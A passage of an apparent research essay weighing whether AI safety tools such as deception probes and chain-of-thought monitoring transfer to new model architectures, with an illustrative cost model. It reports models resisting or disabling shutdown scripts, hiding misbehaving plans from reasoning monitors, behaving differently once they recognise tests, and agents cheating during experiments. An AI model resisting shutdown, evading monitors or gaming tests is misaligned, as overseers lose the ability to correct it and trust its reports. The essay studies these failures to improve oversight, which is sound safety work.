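"Artifact" may be too strong a word, because Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But the calculation above doesn't guarantee a large effect, since the step can point mostly in directions unrelated to the trait. Nief and colleagues' results are consistent with this, and are a reason to treat subliminal learning as modest evidence about how traits spread.

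### Training that makes networks more alike

Changing how networks are trained could also increase convergence. Jones and colleagues (2022) proposed that image networks become highly similar, whatever their architecture, when adversarial training teaches them to resist misleading changes to their inputs. If so, developers might be able to train networks so that results carry over between architectures. Klabunde and colleagues also tested whether the similarity holds beyond the full ImageNet dataset.

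On two smaller datasets, ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only the nearest-neighbour measure, one of the four they used, showed a statistically significant increase in similarity as networks became more resistant. The convergence therefore depended on the training data as well as the method.

A different test gave more consistent results. The researchers altered an unrelated image until one network represented it almost exactly as it represented a chosen target. The altered image then contained the features of the target that this network used, and few others. As resistance to adversarial attacks increased, other networks' representations of these images became more similar on all three datasets. Adversarial training seems to make networks rely on more of the same features, even when their representations of ordinary images do not converge.

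These networks are a simple case of shared concepts with different decisions. By three of the four measures, the most resistant networks' representations were even more alike on images they classified differently than on images they classified the same way. Retraining only the last layer made their answers more alike, which is encouraging for alignment by default because it means a small correction can be enough once the representations are shared. But the researchers could make that correction because they had the right label for every training image, and nobody has such labels for situations where a model's dishonesty would go unnoticed.

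### Reading a model's written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a safety method in which a person or another model reads the steps a model writes before it answers or acts, and looks for signs of misbehaviour. It doesn't require a probe or access to activations. It works only if the model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning influences what the model does, and the text describes that reasoning in a way the overseer can understand. All three conditions depend on training.

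The *PRISM* experiments show how much training affects even the first. On mathematics problems, the LLaMA base model's median response was 158 tokens. Mid-training raised it to 1,052, and reinforcement learning raised it again to 1,188. For Granite, mid-training raised the median from 120 to 2,254, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 1,700. An overseer would have had little to read from either base model. The shorter Granite responses were also slightly more accurate, so a developer who rewards only correct answers could unintentionally reduce visible reasoning.

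Whether the reasoning influences the model's actions can vary between runs of the same training. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model with two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three random seeds for each. Its measure of how the model's actions depend on the reasoning was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for the accuracy objective, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the faithfulness objective. The averages, about 0.03 and 0.08, differ by much less than the highest and lowest accuracy runs do. The forum argument predicts this kind of variation, but three runs per objective are too few to show how common it is.

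If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, a model can earn that reward either by no longer planning to misbehave or by no longer writing such plans down, and the overseer sees the same text in both cases. Evidence that monitoring works on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a successor trained with different rewards, even if the two have the same architecture and nearly identical representations. Developers would have to test monitoring again after each change of training, and the differences between seeds suggest that they should test the specific model they plan to release.

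## What this means for choosing research

A developer who replaces a model every few months can't repeat every safety experiment each time. The developer can either rebuild a tool, such as a probe that monitors for deception, from the new model's activations or carry over the old version and check that it still works. The better choice depends on the resources each option requires, how likely the tool is to transfer, and how likely the check is to detect a failure. Research can change all three factors, so the same comparison helps in deciding what to study.

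### An illustrative decision model

The numbers in this model are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Rebuilding a tool costs b = 100. Carrying it over costs only a check, c = 10, and the tool transfers with probability p. If it doesn't transfer, the check misses the failure with probability m, and the developer then relies on a broken tool at a cost of L = 10,000. If the check catches the failure, the developer rebuilds the tool after all. The expected cost of carrying is therefore

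c + (1 − p)[(1 − m)b + mL]

The model assumes that rebuilding always works and that the check never rejects a working tool.

If p is 0.9 and the check misses 5% of failures, carrying costs 10 + 0.1 × (95 + 500) = 69.5 on average, which is less than rebuilding. If the check misses half of all failures, carrying costs 10 + 0.1 × (50 + 5,000) = 515, about five times as much as rebuilding. In general, carrying is cheaper when

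p > 1 − (b − c) / [(1 − m)b + mL]

| Chance that the check misses a failure (m) | Carrying is cheaper if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

Steering a model towards refusal belongs near the top of the table because anyone can see whether the model refuses. A refusal direction carried over from another model is worth trying even if it has only a one in five chance of working and nobody knows why the two models correspond.

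Tools for catching a model that conceals its aims belong near the bottom, because a model that fools the tool may also fool the check. Even thorough checks can miss serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added direct tests for those behaviours, which should lower m for similar failures, but not necessarily for kinds nobody has seen yet.

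A record of past successes can justify carrying a tool over to a new architecture when m is low, but hardly when m is high. If the architectures tried so far were independent draws from the same population as the next one, 19 successes without a failure would show with 95% confidence that p is above the threshold for m = 0.05. For m = 0.5, where the exact threshold is 0.982, it would take 167 successes, and researchers have nowhere near that many architectures to test. The record also becomes less reliable as m rises, because missed failures are counted as successes. With p at 0.9 and m at 0.5, 95% of checks would find nothing wrong, although the tool would work in only 90% of cases.

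### What an explanation would be worth

An explanation of convergence could let researchers tell from a new model's design and training whether a tool will transfer. If p is 0.9 and they could always tell, the developer would carry the tool to nine models in ten, check it each time at a cost of 10, and rebuild it for the tenth. The average cost per model would be 19 when rebuilding costs 100, and 11 when it costs 20. The table compares these averages with the cost of the cheaper option, carrying or rebuilding, when there is no explanation.

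| m | Lowest cost without an explanation, b = 100 | Saving from the explanation | Lowest cost without an explanation, b = 20 | Saving from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 (carry) | 1 | 12 (carry) | 1 |
| 0.05 | 69.5 (carry) | 50.5 | 20 (rebuild) | 9 |
| 0.5 | 100 (rebuild) | 81 | 20 (rebuild) | 9 |

If the check catches every failure, knowing why representations converge saves almost no work, so unexplained convergence may be enough to act on. An explanation becomes more valuable as failures get harder to detect, but it can never save more work than rebuilding would take.

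That limit holds only if rebuilding always works, which is doubtful for a model that conceals its aims. To build a deception probe, researchers need examples in which they know the model is deceiving someone, and they may not be able to get any from such a model. If 5% of rebuilt tools failed unnoticed, the expected cost of rebuilding would rise from 100 to 600. With p at 0.9 and m at 0.5, carrying a tool over would then cost 540, and a perfect explanation would cut that to 69, saving 471. An explanation is therefore most valuable when researchers can neither detect failures nor trust a rebuilt tool.

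The explanation would also have to be very reliable. If a tool failed in 2% of the models where researchers expected it to work, and the check missed half of those failures, carrying the tool over would cost 111, so a dependable rebuild at 100 would be better. The explanation must also cover everything the tool depends on, which may include more than the structure the models share.

Five uses of research effort would affect different parts of this calculation:

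| Use of effort | What it could change | When it is worth most |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining why networks converge | Researchers know in advance where a tool will transfer | Failures are hard to detect, and there is time to find the explanation |
| Repeating findings across architectures | Better estimates of p, and evidence about scope conditions | The next design resembles one that researchers have tested |
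| Using methods that assume little about architecture | Higher p | Designs change often and failures are easy to see |
| Making rebuilding cheap | Lower b | Researchers can measure whether the rebuilt tool works |
| Working directly on current models | Safer models now, which can help with later ones | Today's models help build their successors |

### Explaining why networks converge

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that several lines of research are becoming a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They treat behaviours that recur across many systems as a guide to what the theory should explain. They also want the theory's limits to be stated explicitly, as they are in physics. For a safety tool, this would mean knowing the conditions under which it works before using it on a new model.

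Developers can already tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, on a small model and use the results in a larger one, because theorists have worked out how training changes with a network's width. This saves the large amount of compute needed to tune the larger model directly. An explanation of why representations converge would need to provide similar guidance for safety tools, including any adjustment a tool needs in the new model.

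Learning mechanics may be too coarse for this. Simon and colleagues want it mainly to predict aggregate statistics and average behaviour, but a deception probe may depend on a single direction and matter most on unusual inputs.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, proposes that training data matters more than architecture. He points out that one architecture trained on different datasets produces completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. If he is right, developers could mainly compare training data to judge whether a tool will transfer. But the training objective also mattered in the maze experiments by Halvagal and colleagues, so comparing data may not be enough.

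*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a researcher at OpenAI, argues for trying to understand networks completely. It predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will look very different from current models. Researchers who know why a method works would then be more likely to notice which changes will break it. In the decision model, this understanding would both lower m and improve predictions of p.

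The essay reports progress towards this goal. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 in total. More recent circuits for behaviours of similar complexity need only about six channels and neurons. However, these circuits come from new models trained to have few connections, so the comparison doesn't show that existing models have become much easier to understand.

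One commenter on the essay doubts that people can completely understand an AI system, because it contains too much detail about the world for a person to grasp, and hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate an explanation. The commenter still wants researchers to pursue this work, partly because it seems more likely than other approaches to apply to very different future systems.

### Repeating findings and using less demanding methods

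Researchers can repeat an experiment on another architecture without waiting for a theory. Testing a language model without a residual stream would be especially informative, because it could reveal a limit on where the result holds that did not show up in any earlier trial.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives similar advice to people who expect AI to change fundamentally. It suggests studying topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. It also says that "much of what the mech interp community does anyway doesn't transfer well".

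Researchers can also prepare for unfamiliar designs by using methods that depend little on a model's architecture. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of math problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This method doesn't require access to activations, so researchers could use it on any model that writes out its reasoning.

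The finding about Gemini carried over less well than the method. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Reading a model's reasoning may also stop working. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind says it expects developers to eventually adopt models that reason in vectors, which would break chain-of-thought monitoring.

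Methods that rely on behaviour are also weakest against deception. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares using them to asking people whether they are terrorists. Such a method can work on almost every architecture and still miss the failures that matter most. In the decision model, a method with p = 0.95 and m = 0.5 has an expected cost of 262.5, well above the cost of rebuilding.

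### Rebuilding for each new model

If rebuilding tools for a new architecture took little enough effort, developers would have little reason to carry old ones over. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do part of that work. For each of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, they gave five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the problem in a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

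For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding training compute. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had earlier reported an agent that reduced several safety failures with little human help.

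The agents also scored higher than the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The retraining made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. All ten still passed the test of general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. The agents also needed supervision, since a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though none of these attempts became a reported result.

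These experiments make it more plausible that results could be rebuilt with little effort, but the agents retrained models to behave better and did not build probes or other interpretability tools. The agents also needed good benchmarks, and optimising for only one did not produce results that generalised. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Automated rebuilding may therefore be easiest for failures that are already easy to measure, where developers have less need of an explanation.

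### Working on the models that build the next ones

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) observes that frontier models now contribute to the development of their successors. If today's models are trustworthy, they could help developers test and align the next generation, even if its architecture is new and no old probe works on it. Safety work on current models would then remain useful whether or not their successors share their representations.

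Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

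The Google DeepMind team recommends that more interpretability researchers work on current models. It no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely and instead looks for proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that resemble problems it expects in future ones. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and outperformed sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years.

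This shows that a simple tool can be useful without a full understanding of the model, but not that the same direction, or even the same method, will work in a model with another architecture. Google DeepMind accepts that proxy tasks are imperfect and warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions while missing strategic deception.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, is unsure how much success with one generation helps with the next. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that getting the early stages right might make people more confident about later systems, then added, "Or maybe not." Small risks could add up across generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of helping to make the next one safe, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60%.

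One critic of the team's approach argues that researchers who judge projects by their expected impact will miss important discoveries, because nobody can predict what a fundamental discovery will be good for. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. The blogger Strad suggests that if convergence is limited and each model needs separate study, researchers should prioritize the models most capable of large-scale misalignment.

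### How timelines affect the choice

Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. So he called for much more work on interpretability and for export controls on chips, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years and let them use some of it on safety. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

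Short timelines make an explanation less valuable because it applies to fewer models. If an explanation takes 1,000 units of effort to find and its benefit is worth 81 units per model, the benefit exceeds the effort after 13 models. If tools are easy to rebuild and the benefit falls to 9, that takes 112 models. But if 5% of rebuilt tools fail unnoticed and the benefit is 471, three models are enough. A developer who expected to build only five more models before the most dangerous systems arrive would therefore look for an explanation only in the last case. Fewer models would be needed if the same explanation covered several tools.

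Short timelines also leave less time for architectures to change. The Google DeepMind team considers it plausible that AGI will arrive in two to five years. If it does, the team expects that the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current language models. That similarity would make tools more likely to transfer. But training methods, which also affect transfer, can change within months.

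Hoogland compares AI with the steam engine to argue for more theory. After a boiler explosion killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. It also called for research into the underlying laws, but an adequate theory took another two to five decades. The example also supports the pragmatic view, because the committee could recommend useful precautions without the theory. But the failure of a deception probe, unlike a boiler explosion, could go unnoticed.

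Several developments would make transfer more valuable. Slower progress would give researchers more time to find explanations and more models to use them on. Rebuilding could become harder if new models needed scarce expert labels, or impossible for outsiders if developers restricted access to activations. Developers may also need a working monitor during training, before they have time to build a new one. AI agents could speed up theoretical work too, so automation may reduce the work needed to find explanations as well as to rebuild.

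### Experiments that would help decide

Researchers could test this directly by predicting which tools will fail on a new design before anyone tries them. One team could base its predictions on an explanation of convergence, another on how often each tool had transferred before, and a third on the similarity between the models' representations. Each team would give a probability that each tool will work, and its score would be the average squared difference between those probabilities and the results, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

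For example, eight of ten tools might work. A team that gave every tool a probability of 0.8 would score 0.16, where lower is better. A team that gave the eight successes 0.95 and the two failures 0.2 would score 0.01. A team that was 90% confident in all ten would score 0.17, slightly worse than the team that relied on the overall success rate. Explanations would deserve more investment if predictions based on them repeatedly scored better than predictions based on the overall success rate, across designs that differed in important ways.

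Researchers could also test Hoogland's claim about data by training a transformer and a recurrent model on ordinary human text, and another of each on artificial text with different statistical patterns. They would then test whether tools developed on each model work on the other three. If data matters most, tools should transfer between architectures trained on the same text but fail between models of the same architecture trained on different text. The opposite result would suggest that architecture matters more. To separate the effect of the training objective, they could repeat the test with models trained by reinforcement learning.

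The decision model depends heavily on m, the chance that a check misses a broken tool. Researchers could estimate m by deliberately breaking tools and measuring how often a check detects the fault. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which one group gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. Researchers could similarly judge deception probes without knowing which ones work. If they caught all 60 broken probes, they could be 95% confident that m was below about 0.05 for failures of that kind. Google DeepMind warns that some successful searches relied on obviously suspicious training documents, so deception that arises on its own might be harder to detect.

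An experiment could compare transferring tools from older models with building new ones. Two groups would receive the same budget, access to automated researchers, and a new model with several hidden problems. One group would start with tools from older models, and the other would build its own from scratch. The organisers would keep some of the problems out of every available benchmark and test all the tools again after training the model further with reinforcement learning. If the group that built new tools did as well on the problems without benchmarks, there would be much less reason to study transfer.
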